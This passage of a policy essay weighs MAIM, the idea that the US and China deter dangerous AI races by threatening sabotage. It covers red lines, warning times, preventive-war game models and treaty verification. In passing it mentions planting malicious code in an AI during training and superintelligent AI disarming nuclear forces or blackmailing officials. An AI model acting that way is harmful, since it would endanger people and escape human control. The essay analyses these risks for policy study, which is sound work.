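Each side would also have to watch many laboratories. Arnold counts at least a dozen in the United States working on the most advanced models, some with several sites, and more in allied European countries. He thinks China can monitor its rival more easily, because security at American companies is poor, while Chinese companies work closely with a government that faces few limits on domestic surveillance. The United States can learn something from the models that Chinese companies publish. Still, if China can see more than the United States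 can, American officials have to guess more than Chinese officials do and are more likely to misjudge when to act.

A spy who can see how a model is progressing may also be able to copy it, so a company that discovers a spy cannot tell whether a foreign government wanted to monitor its progress or steal the model. Arnold also expects governments to spread false information that makes them look less advanced, because rivals are less likely to sabotage a country that seems to be behind.

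Hendrycks and Khoja agree that poor visibility raises the risk of conflict, but they say this is true of any race to superintelligence, not just MAIM. That is a fair defence of their policy, though it doesn't support the claim that a stalemate would buy time, because bad information can end a stalemate early whatever the cause.

Even a clear view of a data centre may not reveal its purpose. In the collection by Kreps and colleagues, the political scientists Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe place AI in a "dead zone" for arms control, because its civilian and military uses are often identical and checking them would expose economic and military secrets. They propose that leading states and companies form a cartel to make military systems recognisable, for example through distinctive hardware or watermarks that inspectors can verify. This might reassure a government worried about AI weapons, but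 it would do less to reveal a commercial laboratory using AI to design more capable AI, which is what most worries supporters of MAIM.

### What a red line has to do

David Abecassis sets out seven conditions for successful deterrence in MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025). Three concern the red line. A rival must be unable to reach the dangerous result without crossing the line, outsiders must be able to monitor it, and the country making the threat must be able to communicate clearly where it is. The other four are that the threatening country has the means to act, that it has the will to act, that the harm outweighs what the rival hopes to gain, and that the rival's leaders weigh costs and benefits.

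An intelligence recursion meets the first condition fairly well. Hendrycks and Khoja call it the most plausible path to AI dominance, and most leading AI companies plan to attempt one. It meets the monitoring condition much less well, because from outside, a data centre where AI systems write software for customers looks like one where they design their successors.

Abecassis also thinks a recursion comes too late to be a good red line. A fleet of AI programmers is a normal commercial product, and turning it into a fleet of AI researchers might take little time. That could soon lead to something like a cyberweapon that disables a nuclear arsenal, so a government that waits for the recursion itself has almost no margin for error.

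The two countries could instead draw the line at any model capable of starting a recursion. Such a model would be hard to define, because AI systems tend to improve at many things together, and one that is better at programming in general is usually also better at AI research. Developers cannot reliably predict what their next model will be able to do, and foreign spies would do no better. Developers can also make a finished model more capable with further training or better software tools, so a model that tested below the line might cross it months later.

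Abecassis argues that the plan to solve this with inspections is circular. MAIM's supporters expect the threat of sabotage to make rivals open their data centres. But the threat applies to activity beyond the red line, and a government cannot tell whether a rival has crossed it until the data centres are open. The only solution he sees is to threaten things unrelated to dangerous AI until the rival agrees to inspections, but he expects states to resist this as blackmail.

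Spies already learn something about foreign laboratories, so a government could start with a rough suspicion and demand better information. But a rival that is threatened on the basis of rough suspicion may conclude, as Iran has, that openness would not protect it.

### Crossing the line by degrees

AI developers already use their own systems in their research. The American company Anthropic, for example, says its Claude models write most of its code. Hendrycks and Khoja distinguish this kind of assistance from a recursion, but some companies intend to go much further. In October 2025, OpenAI set a goal of building an automated AI researcher by March 2028.

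If companies hand over the work to AI a little at a time, there may be no single day when a government can say that a rival has begun recursive self-improvement. Abecassis expects the help that AI gives researchers to grow smoothly, which would benefit a country that advanced in steps too small to provoke an attack. Delaney likewise calls recursive self-improvement a fuzzy and continuous threshold.

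The last few steps in automating research matter most because they speed it up the most. Suppose AI does a share *s* of the research instantly and people do the rest at their usual speed. Research then goes 1/(1 − *s*) times as fast, which is twice as fast when AI does half the work, ten times at 90%, and a hundred times at 99%. Real gains would be smaller, because experiments take computing time whoever designs them. But a rival whose spies reported a rise from 90% to 99% might think little had changed, even though research had become up to ten times faster.

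For now, a foreign government can learn something about how close a rival is to advanced AI from what the rival's companies announce. Those companies would probably announce less if their statements could provoke an attack. The threat of sabotage might therefore remove one of the best sources of information about when sabotage was justified.

### How much warning there would be

Abecassis wrote that a recursion might go too quickly for rivals to detect it and respond. Hendrycks and Khoja take this to mean days to weeks. They reply that in most projections, a recursion takes months to years to reach superintelligence, which would leave plenty of time for sabotage. All of these figures are forecasts, because nobody has observed a recursion.

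The length of the recursion has to be compared with the time a rival needs to respond. Barnett and Scher's general rule is that countries must detect and stop dangerous development faster than any one of them can secretly break out. The table gives invented but plausible response times, in weeks, for two countries. One starts from scratch when the recursion begins. The other already has agents in its rival's laboratories, malicious software in the rival's data centres and a plan approved by its own leaders.

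| Step | Unprepared country | Prepared country |
|---|---|---|
| Notice that research has sped up | 6 | 2 |
| Trace it to a particular programme | 3 | 1 |
| Decide what to do | 2 | 0.5 |
| Carry out the sabotage | 3 | 0.5 |
| Total | 14 | 4 |

If the recursion takes one year, both countries act in time, the unprepared one with 38 weeks to spare and the prepared one with 48. If it takes one month (about 4.3 weeks), the unprepared country acts nearly ten weeks too late, and the prepared country succeeds with about two days left.

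The deadline for sabotage is probably earlier than the end of the recursion, because an AI system close to superintelligence might help its owner find and block the sabotage. Suppose a project becomes too capable to stop once the recursion is half over. In a one-month recursion, the prepared country would then act almost two weeks too late. In a one-year recursion, the unprepared country would still have 12 weeks left after its first attempt. If each new attempt takes five weeks to decide on and carry out, it could try twice more. An escalation ladder requires this extra time, because a government that starts with mild sabotage must be able to see it fail before trying something stronger.

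Sabotage also would not restore the earlier balance, even if it came in time, because it would not erase all the progress the rival had already made. At the tenfold speed that Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) imagine, 14 weeks of recursion would produce about 2.7 years of ordinary progress.

Delaney points out that a very slow recursion might never give its owner a decisive lead, because rivals would keep pace or steal the models. A very fast one would be over before rivals noticed. Sabotage is therefore both useful and possible only at speeds in between, and he expects a recursion lasting months to years to fall in that range. His view is reasonable given how steadily AI has improved, though he accepts that a large algorithmic breakthrough could take China by surprise.

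### Can a vague line deter?

Hendrycks and Khoja say that deterrence does not need a precise red line. Besides the American position on cyberattacks, they point to law, where vague words such as "reasonable" still restrain people. They accept that some thresholds, including "AGI", are too vague to be useful, and want governments to keep discussing how they would respond to particular developments. Delaney gives the example of Russian jets in NATO airspace. Nobody knows exactly what a jet would have to do before a member country shot it down, but Russia would probably be bolder if it knew that nobody would shoot.

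These examples show that a government can be vague about its response and still deter. But in each of them, both sides can see the act itself. NATO's radars track the jet, and everyone notices if the power grid goes down. In Abecassis's example of deterrence over Taiwan, the United States leaves its response to an invasion deliberately unclear, but an invasion would be obvious. With an intelligence recursion, the two governments might disagree about whether anything had happened. The legal comparison has a similar weakness, because a judge hears evidence from both sides before deciding what was reasonable, and no court could do this for the United States and China.

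A vague line can still restrain a cautious government, which may stop well short of a limit it cannot locate, particularly if its own officials are unsure how fast their research is moving. A bolder government may treat the same uncertainty as permission to take one more step. Vague threats therefore work best when both governments are already cautious, and they protect a stalemate less well against a new leader who is willing to gamble.

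### Missing a real bid or attacking a harmless project

A government that watches a rival's AI projects can see a threat where there is none, or miss a real one. Arnold imagines the United States seeing China stockpile advanced chips and concluding that China is racing ahead, when China is preparing a national cloud-computing service. The United States then sabotages the harmless project, and China retaliates. In his other example, American agencies fail to notice that Chinese researchers have started using a powerful new model design, and China reaches superintelligence first.

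Better intelligence reduces both errors, but at any given quality of intelligence, a government can reduce one only by accepting more of the other. Real bids for dominance are likely to be rare, so even good spies would raise many false alarms. Suppose 50 of every 1,000 projects are real bids, and analysts flag 90% of the real bids and 10% of the harmless projects. They would flag 45 real bids and 95 harmless projects, so about two-thirds of their warnings would be wrong.

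Whether to act on such a warning depends on how much worse one error seems than the other. If leaders think that missing a real bid would be ten times as bad as attacking a harmless project, acting is the better choice whenever the chance of a real bid is above about 9%. Each warning in the example has a 32% chance of being real, so they would act on all of them. The stakes that are supposed to make MAIM's threats believable also make mistaken attacks more likely.

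Michael Mazarr's *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* reaches a similar conclusion without calculations. He and two colleagues at RAND had warned that rivals who could not tell when the critical moment had arrived would watch each other with near paranoia, in what they called a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror". Mazarr expects superintelligence to emerge through many small steps, at different times in different fields, so that no single advance gives one country total dominance.

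If Mazarr is right, missing one step matters less than Arnold fears, and governments have less reason to attack on weak evidence. They also have less reason to believe that either side is about to win, which is the belief that would make them want a stalemate. Mazarr would replace the threat of sabotage with promises not to attack, better intelligence and stronger defences, including hiding and dispersing AI facilities. Hiding and dispersing them would make American projects safer but harder for China to see. This might work if China trusted the promises, but otherwise the hidden facilities would give it another reason to assume the worst.

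Sarah Kreps, in the collection by Kreps and colleagues, thinks the main danger is a long period of uncertainty before AGI, when states may misjudge each other's abilities and intentions. She suggests that a faster and more open race could be safer because it would shorten that period. Miles Brundage replies in the same collection that speed is itself dangerous, since competing companies and governments neglect safety and security. A stalemate would avoid some of that haste, but only by prolonging the uncertainty. Kreps's argument is a good reason to use the early part of a stalemate to help each side see the other's abilities and intentions more clearly, before trying to settle anything larger.

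### An earlier line

Abecassis would solve much of the problem by moving the red line earlier, to things outsiders can observe, such as the manufacture of advanced chips or their concentration in large data centres. In the example above, suppose the line is crossed 13 weeks before the recursion begins. If the unprepared country starts its 14-week response then, it acts one week into the recursion, early enough to stop even one that takes a month.

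An earlier threshold also covers harmless projects. Data centres that could support a recursion also run medical research and customer service, and Abecassis accepts that his approach would delay some of the benefits of AI. Hendrycks and colleagues want everyday AI to continue during the standoff. Both governments would accept this more readily, but it leaves much less warning. No threshold proposed so far is at once easy to see, early enough to be useful and possible to respect without giving up much.

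An earlier line based on chips would also become less reliable over time. Barnett and Scher note that if a dangerous advance needed only a little extra training of an existing model, rivals might get no warning from watching data centres. Once AI systems can automate AI research, breakout times could be very short even for a country with limited computing power. Governments might then have to delete those systems and return to weaker ones, and neither side could easily confirm that the other had kept no copies.

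## Would either side carry out the threat, and when would it strike early?

Even if each government could see exactly how far the other's AI projects had got, a stalemate could collapse in two opposite ways. If the leading country thinks its rival would never dare to sabotage its projects, it has no reason to hold back, and the race resumes. If the rival thinks the leader is about to become unbeatable, it may attack while it still can.

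### Why a country that is losing ground might attack

In *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), James Fearon asked why states fight when war is so costly. Fighting destroys things that both sides value, so some settlement would usually leave both better off. One reason they may fail to reach it is the commitment problem, which the Baruch Plan also ran into. A weakening country cannot count on a rival that is growing stronger to keep today's bargain, so it may prefer to fight now, even if both sides are rational and well informed.

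A small example shows when this happens. Two countries compete for a prize worth 1 now and another worth 1 later. Both discount the future slightly, so they value the later prize at 0.9 today. If they fight now, the winner keeps both prizes, worth 1.9 together, and the war reduces each side's payoff by *c*. The rising country would win with probability 0.3 now and with a higher probability, *p*, later.

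The declining country has a 0.7 chance of winning today, so fighting now is worth 0.7 × 1.9 − *c* to it. The most the rising country can offer to prevent this is the whole of the first prize. When the second prize comes up, the declining country can expect only what it could get by fighting at that point, which is 1 − *p* − *c*, or nothing if that is negative. It therefore attacks now if

0.7 × 1.9 − *c* > 1 + 0.9 × max(0, 1 − *p* − *c*).

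| Cost of war (*c*) | Rising side's later chance of winning (*p*) | Value of attacking now | Value of waiting | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.95 | 1.28 | 1.00 | Attack |
| 0.05 | 0.60 | 1.28 | 1.315 | Wait |
| 0.50 | 0.95 | 0.83 | 1.00 | Wait |

The attack in the top row is a waste, because both countries would prefer a deal. Suppose the rising country gave up the first prize and 0.35 of the second. The declining country would get 1.315, more than the 1.28 it expects from war, and the rising country would get 0.585, more than the 0.52 it expects. But when the second prize came up, the rising country could win 0.90 of it by fighting, so it would have no reason to settle for 0.65. The declining country expects this, so it attacks.

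When war costs 0.05, the declining country attacks if *p* will be above about 0.64. It would therefore accept a moderate loss of power but not a collapse. If superintelligence gives its owner control of everything, *p* is close to 1, so the first country to build it would find it very hard to reassure the other.

Delaney finds it hard to imagine anything the United States could do before gaining a decisive advantage that would bind it afterwards, because the usual international pressures would no longer work. He considers writing the promise into the AI itself. The system would refuse to help overthrow foreign governments and would block anyone from building a replacement without the same rule. He suspects the United States would be reluctant to limit itself this way. China would also need proof that the AI had this rule and that nobody could remove it.

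He adds that the United States might not use such an advantage against China even if it could. A confrontation would divert resources from a booming economy and sacrifice trade, and a few surviving Chinese warheads could still destroy American cities. The prediction is reasonable, but Chinese leaders would have to stake their country's survival on it. Hendrycks and Khoja doubt that any rival would take that risk, and say that Russia would not be reassured by an American promise to use superintelligence only for peaceful purposes.

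Proposals to win first and be generous afterwards have the same problem. In 2024 Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, recommended that the United States build a healthy lead and then use it to set up an international safety regime. Rendall and colleagues object that he seems to assume China would let the United States reach superintelligence without starting a preventive war. In the example, the United States would in effect be offering to share the second prize, but nobody could force it to keep its word.

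Limiting the shift in power does more to prevent an early attack than promising to behave well afterward. In the example, whenever war costs less than 0.33, the declining country attacks if *p* will be 0.95 but waits if it will be 0.60. Verified limits on AI development could keep *p* low, which a treaty that only divided the gains from superintelligence could not do.

### The cost of war works in both directions

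In the bottom row of the table, war would be so damaging that the rival will not attack even when *p* is 0.95. The rising country therefore knows it can carry on. MAIM relies on the rival being willing to act in this situation, so the fear of nuclear war that prevents a preventive attack also weakens the threat of sabotage.

A country loses much less by sabotage than by war, unless the sabotage leads to war. Suppose it would lose 0.05 from the operation itself and 20 from a nuclear war, about ten times the value of everything at stake. If *r* is the chance that the operation escalates to nuclear war, the expected loss is 0.05 + 20*r*. With *p* at 0.95, the declining country acts only if this is below 0.33, so *r* must be below 1.4%. A Chinese leader would go ahead at an estimated risk of 1% but not at 2%. Nobody can estimate such a risk so precisely, and American leaders would have to guess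 what the Chinese leader believed.

The calculation treats a failed attack as a total defeat, which is too harsh, because a country whose hackers fail can often try again. A country can use milder methods to reduce the risk of escalation, but Mueller observes, in the collection by Kreps and colleagues, that an attack small enough to hide may also be too small to achieve much.

Fearon's essay in the same collection gives some reason to believe the threat anyway. He compares a crisis between nuclear powers to an auction in which the bids are risks of nuclear war. The country that cares more can bid higher, even if it has the weaker army. A government that expects to lose its independence has more at stake than one that hopes to gain supremacy, so the country behind in AI has an advantage. It would lose some of that advantage once it attacked the leading country's territory, because that country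 would then be defending its homeland too.

### Why the leader might call the bluff

Wildeford and Delaney, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won’t work*, argue that the target of sabotage could deter it. They point out that the American nuclear posture review of 2018 left open a nuclear response to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack. Chinese leaders might choose to risk American domination rather than nuclear war. Hendrycks and Khoja treat the American position on such attacks as an effective deterrent. If it is, it also deters the attacks on American data centres that MAIM requires, and their reply does not address this problem.

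Wildeford and Delaney also list seven features that make nuclear retaliation believable, and judge whether an AI standoff has each of them.

| Feature of nuclear deterrence | In an AI standoff |
|---|---|
| There is a clear act to respond to | Missing |
| The other side can see it coming | Missing |
| The victim knows who did it | Missing |
| The ability to respond survives a first strike | Uncertain |
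| The response is very likely to succeed | Uncertain |
| The weapons stay under their owner's control | Uncertain |
| Both sides understand the situation | Missing |

Hendrycks and Khoja consider this the wrong test for a scheme that does not rely on retaliation. They are right that some of the seven features then matter much less, particularly knowing who attacked and surviving a first strike. But the sabotage still has to work, and the leader has to expect that it will. Wildeford and Delaney note that the owner of a wrecked data centre could rebuild it or move its work elsewhere. Nuclear deterrence does not face this uncertainty, because everyone knows what a nuclear weapon does to a city.

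Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr, the three RAND researchers who warned of a hair-trigger balance, also think neither country has the means to carry out the threat. As Mazarr restates their case, neither could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without nuclear weapons. He adds that a country that reached superintelligence before being attacked could block the attack, so a country that raced fast enough could ignore the threat. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that a few very large data centres and fragile chip supply chains are sufficient targets. Both groups could be right about different goals, since disrupting the largest projects for some months takes far fewer successful attacks than disabling a whole industry.

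The three RAND researchers also call the threat "unilateral and coercive". Hendrycks and Khoja reply that this confuses self-defence with aggression, because a bid for total dominance is itself coercive and might count as an act of war. This ethical dispute also affects the threat's credibility, because leaders are more likely to carry out a threat they can defend to their own public and allies.

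At present, a government would struggle to justify such a strike. Wildeford and Delaney point out that governments treat training an AI system as normal business and a missile strike on a data centre as an outrage. Hendrycks and Khoja expect attitudes to change, and note that mutual assured destruction would have sounded absurd in 1930. But governments came to accept that idea after atomic bombs had destroyed two cities and many tests had shown what larger bombs could do. There may be no comparable demonstration of what superintelligence can do until it is too late to stop it.

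American leaders might also think that China was bluffing. Delaney notes that China has a long history of issuing "final warnings" without following through. Like Hendrycks and Khoja, he suggests that a country could prove it was serious by starting with mild sabotage and gradually escalating. This would show that it was willing to use hackers, which nobody doubts, but it would be much weaker evidence that it would fire missiles if the hackers failed.

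Even a believable threat has to leave the leader a way to back down. Hawks would call a slowdown weak, and Wildeford and Delaney point out that the United States also might not want to give up the chance to make the world more liberal and democratic. Delaney suggests that an American president might say the country was slowing down because of its own safety concerns. That would be easier if the threats had been private, but private threats do less to warn companies and the public.

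If the leader ignores the threat and its rival doesn't strike, both countries go back to racing. The Lowy Institute article calls the result a "suicide region", because both countries share the risk of catastrophe while only the winner gets the prize. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang fear that officials in a race would accept a 10% or greater risk of losing control of their AI.

### Would anyone start a war over AI?

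Leaders would start a preventive war only if they were sure enough of the danger to accept an enormous risk. Rendall and colleagues, writing in October 2026, expect many policymakers to dismiss superintelligence as science fiction. They also doubt that cyberattacks would do enough damage. They think nuclear powers are unlikely to fight over harmless-looking research, and cite *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2025), a RAND working paper by Zachary Burdette and Hiwot Demelash. Burdette reached a similar conclusion in *Six Ways AI Could Cause the Next Big War, and Why It Probably Won't*, an article he wrote with Mueller and two other colleagues.

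A year before Rendall and colleagues wrote, Hendrycks and Khoja had already answered the suggestion that governments would not take superintelligence seriously. They say that many American security analysts already understand the danger and that there is no reason to think Chinese analysts are less alert. This makes mild sabotage credible, but it does not show that a president or a general secretary would order a military attack because analysts advised it.

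Another reason Mueller doubts that China would resort to sabotage is that its leaders might be content to let the Americans reach AGI first, expecting to copy the technology and put it to better use. Sabotage would then destroy research they hoped to steal. Chinese leaders might also doubt that Washington could control an AGI built by a private company.

But desperate governments have started wars they were likely to lose. Mueller gives the example of Japan in 1941 and thinks Chinese leaders facing a decisive defeat in AI could feel similarly desperate. Rendall and colleagues point to the Cuban missile crisis, when the United States risked nuclear war rather than let its rival gain an advantage. It is better evidence of willingness to take risks than of willingness to strike, because Kennedy chose a blockade over an air attack and the crisis ended in a trade.

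A country that already had AGI might also strike its competitors to preserve its advantage, a possibility Mueller raises, citing Burdette and Demelash. The commitment problem then affects both sides, because the follower fears what the leader will do once it is ahead, and the leader fears that the follower will catch up or steal its models. A temporary lead would be the most dangerous kind, because the leader would have both the means to attack and a reason to do so soon.

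Governments could also go to war because they misjudge who would win. Rendall and colleagues note that AI is hard to measure, so two governments can reach different conclusions about who is stronger. One may also enter a confrontation without knowing that the other has already hacked its weapons. If both believe they have a good chance of winning, there may be no settlement that both would accept. Fearon's 1995 article identifies this kind of private information as a cause of war separate from the commitment problem. Secret sabotage adds to this private information, which inspections could reduce.

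War may be most likely to start over something other than AI. Taiwan makes a large share of the world's advanced chips, and China claims the island. Rendall and colleagues think that an AI race would make a crisis there more likely to lead to war. Delaney adds that if the United States and China were already fighting over Taiwan, attacks on American data centres would seem much less outlandish. A dispute that AI negotiators have no power to settle can therefore end a stalemate in AI.

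Hendrycks and Khoja write that escalation is unavoidable if states are rational and do not cooperate, and they propose MAIM as a way to contain it. Mazarr objects that peace in the Cold War depended on neither side being able to win by striking first, and that MAIM reverses this by making the first strike official policy. His objection is strongest for missile attacks, since a published plan to bomb data centres gives their owner a reason to act first. It is weaker for covert cyberattacks, which both countries already carry out without going to war.

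### Could AI undo nuclear deterrence?

Much of this depends on whether superintelligence would let its owner attack a nuclear power safely. If Fearon is right that it would not, *p* stays moderate and both sides have less reason to strike early.

Fearon points to North Korea, which has 7% of America's population and a tiny economy. Its nuclear weapons still make it very hard to invade, and the United States, despite its enormous advantages, has not forced it to give them up. By the same reasoning, an AI boom that made one country far richer than its rival would not let it conquer that rival if the rival could destroy several of its cities.

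To escape retaliation, a country with AGI would have to destroy the other side's nuclear forces or stop almost every weapon from arriving. Destroying the forces would mean finding submarines, mobile launchers, aircraft and buried stores at about the same moment. Fearon expects such an attack to involve thousands of uncertain steps. Suppose the defender has 100 hidden weapons and the attacker has a 99% chance of destroying each one. If the outcomes are independent, the chance of destroying them all is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%. Even at 99.9% per weapon, the chance that at least one survives is nearly 10%.

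Fearon also draws on Edward Geist's *Deterrence Under Uncertainty* (2023), which argues that combining the data needed to find every weapon may be too hard for any computer. Missile defence would face similar problems, because the other side could use missiles that change course unpredictably. Russia is developing Poseidon, a nuclear-powered torpedo that no missile shield could stop, partly, Fearon thinks, because of American missile defences.

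A cyberattack on the systems that control nuclear weapons could disable many of them at once, so their failures would no longer be independent. Fearon replies that the effect would be temporary unless the attacker then destroyed the weapons or overthrew the government. He recommends isolating these systems more strictly from outside networks and using random codes printed on paper. He has no answer to an AI that could brainwash or blackmail the people in charge, although he suspects that there would then be bigger worries than nuclear weapons.

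Other writers are much less confident. Hendrycks and his co-authors, Aschenbrenner, and James Johnson in *AI and the Bomb* (2023) all discuss AI that might locate submarines and mobile launchers or make missile defence nearly perfect. Fearon is reluctant to define superintelligence when nobody can yet conceive of it, but Rendall and colleagues object that a threat can be hard to imagine without being unlikely. For example, people could not have imagined viruses before modern medicine. Rendall and colleagues suggest that humans guessing whether a superintelligence could disarm them may be like gorillas guessing how humans might defeat them.

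Fearon partly anticipates this, writing that if we assume AGI can do anything physics permits, no defence makes sense, and neither does racing, since nobody could trust even their own government with such power. His argument is persuasive about physical attacks, which require a lot of new hardware even if the plan is clever. It is weaker about timing, because countermeasures also take years to build, and he accepts that their speed would depend on politics and bureaucracy. A cyberattack requires much less construction, so the most plausible weak point is an old command system that nobody has updated. Securing it now would cost far less than racing to AGI.

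Leaders might not strike even if they thought the odds had improved. Fearon considers a planned first strike unlikely and worries more about a crisis in which each side fears that the other is about to strike. Rendall and colleagues also worry about such a crisis, including when that fear is unfounded.

Mueller therefore advises the country in the lead not to exaggerate what AGI will do for its armed forces. AI companies have an incentive to exaggerate, because dramatic forecasts attract investors. MAIM supporters' warnings about superweapons help to make the threat of sabotage believable, but they also give a government that believes them more reason to attack early.

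### Hardened and dispersed computing

The leading country could protect its projects instead of accepting their vulnerability. Wildeford and Delaney describe a strategy in which the United States hardens its data centres, conceals its progress and commits itself to massive retaliation against sabotage. They call this risky, but not obviously riskier than MAIM without firm agreement on red lines. It would also preserve the possibility of an American victory, which MAIM gives up.

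RAND researchers Frelinger and Mueller (2026) make a less ambitious proposal in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*. They would make the American AI industry more resilient and develop defences against an adversary's AI-enabled weapons, without racing to AGI or restricting the pace of progress. They present this as a way to avoid disaster whichever country leads. Mazarr's plan to disperse and protect AI facilities is similar, but would also prepare power grids, hospitals and the public for attacks that use AI.

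In the example, at a cost of 0.05, the declining country attacks only if its chance of success is above about 55%. If the leader's fortifications cut that chance from 70% to 50%, the declining country waits. But if it sees construction begin, it may attack before the fortifications are finished. This danger is greatest when the leader is still building during a crisis, so protection is safest when it is already in place.

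This is why Hendrycks and Khoja treat hardening as a possible escalation. They write that if a country did this while refusing all inspections, its rivals could justifiably consider "sober next steps", but they do not say what these are. A government might also harden to keep out terrorists or ordinary hackers, and its rivals would find it hard to tell which motive it had.

Defences also have gaps, and Mueller points out that an attacker can choose the weakest point in a system that includes chip factories, power lines, software and people. Protection deters attacks partly by making them a waste of effort, but a government may still try a cyberattack that takes almost no resources, even if the chance of success is tiny. Mueller thinks the American industry's size and variety already make it hard to cripple, but private companies may resist spending more on resilience if they do not believe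 in the threat.

Spreading the work across many smaller sites would leave fewer obvious targets, but it would not necessarily protect the software. Delaney suggests that China could plant malicious code in an AI system during training, or merely claim to have done so. The United States might then be unable to trust its own AI with military tasks, even if none of the sites had been damaged.

He also considers an attack that many of these defences would not stop. A few nuclear explosions high in the atmosphere would damage power grids and electronics across the United States and could set back its AI by years. But an American leader would find that threat very hard to believe. As protection improves, the attacks that could still work are increasingly those least likely to deter anyone.

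If China could steal the leading American models, it would have less need to destroy the data centres that produced them. But Delaney warns that China might still fall behind with the same models, because it has less computing power to run them on.

### Russia and other third states

An arrangement between the United States and China would leave out countries that can neither compete with the leaders nor reliably sabotage them. The most important is Russia, which has thousands of nuclear warheads but a weak AI industry. It would fall further behind whether one of the leaders built superintelligence alone or the two built it together. The United States and China can each offer to hold back their own AI projects, but Russia has no comparable project to give up, so it can only offer not to interfere.

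Hendrycks and Khoja think that a country like Russia might prefer outright preventive war if it lost hope of disrupting its rivals' projects or stealing their best models. The example gives some idea of why. A weak country is less likely to win a war, but it will accept worse odds if its rivals offer it little. The declining country in the example needs a 55% chance of success before it attacks, because the rising country offers it the whole first prize to keep the peace. A third country that gets only 0.3 of the first prize and expects nothing later would attack, at the same cost of 0.05, if its chance of success were above about 18%.

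Fearon's argument about North Korea implies that Russia's arsenal would protect it from invasion even if it never had advanced AI, which is reassuring if Russian leaders accept it. Russia's response to American missile defence suggests that it would build new weapons before resorting to war, but those weapons could bring their own dangers. Rendall and colleagues cite the Soviet "dead hand", a system for automating the decision to launch, and think that weaker states that are falling behind might be drawn to handing such decisions to AI. People would then have less time to intervene after a false alarm.

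Russia could also upset the stalemate without going to war. Wildeford and Delaney warn that advanced AI could imitate another country's coding style and methods, making it hard to tell who was behind an attack. If Russian hackers ruined an American training run and left Chinese-looking traces, the United States might retaliate against China. Anonymous sabotage may still deter, but for the stalemate to last, each side has to be able to tell that the other did not break it.

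Mueller's advice to invest in identifying attackers is useful whether or not governments adopt MAIM. Identifying attackers threatens nobody who keeps to the rules, unlike fortifying or exposing data centres. He also expects reassurance and rewards to work better on other countries than between the United States and China, at least in the near term. Rewards for Russia could include a share of the economic benefits of AI and a place on inspection teams, which would give it something to lose if the stalemate ended.

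## How much time would an AI agreement need, and how much could a stalemate give?

The nuclear treaties that came into force took a median of about seven and a half years from the first serious proposal. An AI agreement would go through four similar stages. The two governments would have to agree that the danger is serious, negotiate terms, build the means to check compliance, and bring the agreement into force. Some of these stages can overlap, which would make the total time much shorter.

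### Agreeing on the danger

Nobody can reliably estimate how long the first stage would take. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, MIRI's researchers wrote that, as of mid-2025, neither the United States nor China was worried enough about superintelligence to agree to halt AI development. On 28 July 2026, more than 1,000 employees of AI companies published an open letter, quoted in *The UK's next AI bet should be AI verification*. They asked the American government to support an international effort to develop tools for controlling the pace of automated AI development, which is a smaller request than a halt.

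*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) cites the responses to the attacks of 11 September 2001 and to the Cuban missile crisis as signs that a grave enough threat can make even rivals cooperate fairly quickly. The nuclear test ban came about nine months after the Cuban crisis, but diplomats had already been discussing a ban for years. A shock therefore probably helps most when negotiators have a draft to return to.

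The two governments also don't have to agree that a halt is needed now. Barnett and Scher argue that even people who see no need for one today should want the world to be able to stop AI development if it later decides to. A government could therefore help build an off switch before being convinced that it should be used.

### What negotiators would have to settle

MIRI's draft treaty gives an idea of how much countries would have to negotiate. It sets limits on the number of arithmetic operations used to train an AI system. Countries would ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations and require approval for those between 10²² and 10²⁴. Some existing models exceed the upper limit, including DeepSeek's R1, which took about 4 × 10²⁴ operations to train. People could keep using these models, but nobody could give them more than 10²³ operations of further training.

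American and Chinese inspectors would both have to be present before a training run between the two thresholds could start, and either could refuse. The two countries would also form an executive council that could act only by consensus. The Baruch Plan would have taken away the Soviet veto over punishment, whereas this draft gives each power a veto over almost everything. That should make the draft easier to sign, but it would also let each country hold up the other's industry.

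The draft would also require any group of chips with more computing power than 16 Nvidia H100s, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, to be in a declared building that inspectors could enter. Countries would restrict research into better AI training methods. A country that wanted to leave would have to give 12 months' notice and hand over or disable its large chip clusters. As a last resort, members could use cyberattacks or military force against anyone who tried to build superintelligence.

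Limits on chips and training runs alone might take about as long to negotiate as SALT I, which took two and a half years. The research restrictions and the exit terms look much harder to negotiate, because the restrictions would reach into universities and companies, and the exit terms would leave a departing superpower without most of its AI industry.

Bringing the treaty into force would take more time after signature. The draft gives countries 120 days to register every cluster above the 16-chip limit, but an appendix allows up to two years for the smallest. The table compares the appendix's schedule with how long a cluster of each size would take to reach the banned 10²⁴ operations.

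| Cluster size (H100 equivalents) | Time to reach 10²⁴ operations | Registered by |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 1.2 days | Day 1 |
| 1,000 | 12 days | Day 10 |
| 100 | 117 days | Day 100 |
| 16 | 2 years | Year 2 |

Each deadline falls roughly when an unregistered cluster of that size could first break the ban. Most AI chips are in a few large data centres, so inspectors could cover most of the world's AI computing within days. But the schedule assumes that governments have already tracked their chips, prepared secure buildings and trained inspectors. Without that work, the first deadlines would be unrealistic.

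### How long the checks would take to build

Some verification methods are available now. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, rates 20 methods by how close they are to use. Inspectors can visit data centres, cloud companies already record what their customers use, and electricity records can reveal large sites. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) likewise concludes that inspectors could immediately start counting chips and installing cameras to check that none leave the building.

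These methods are better at showing where chips are than what they are used for. Software can recognise AI training from a data centre's power use and network traffic with 95% accuracy, but only when customers are not trying to hide it. A cheat could also split a large training run into smaller ones. Ansari cites a RAND calculation that a run of 5.8 × 10²³ operations could be disguised as 58 runs of 10²², none of which would be above the draft treaty's threshold for approval.

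Engineers have therefore proposed chips that count their own operations and resist tampering, and cryptographic records that prove a model came from the training its owner declared, but neither is ready. Ansari uses an estimate by Onni Aarne and colleagues that leading chip companies would need 18 months to four years to develop mechanisms built into chips, and that it would take another four years for enough of the new chips to come into use, for a total of five and a half to eight years. If work began at the end of 2026, it would finish between mid-2032 and the end of 2034.

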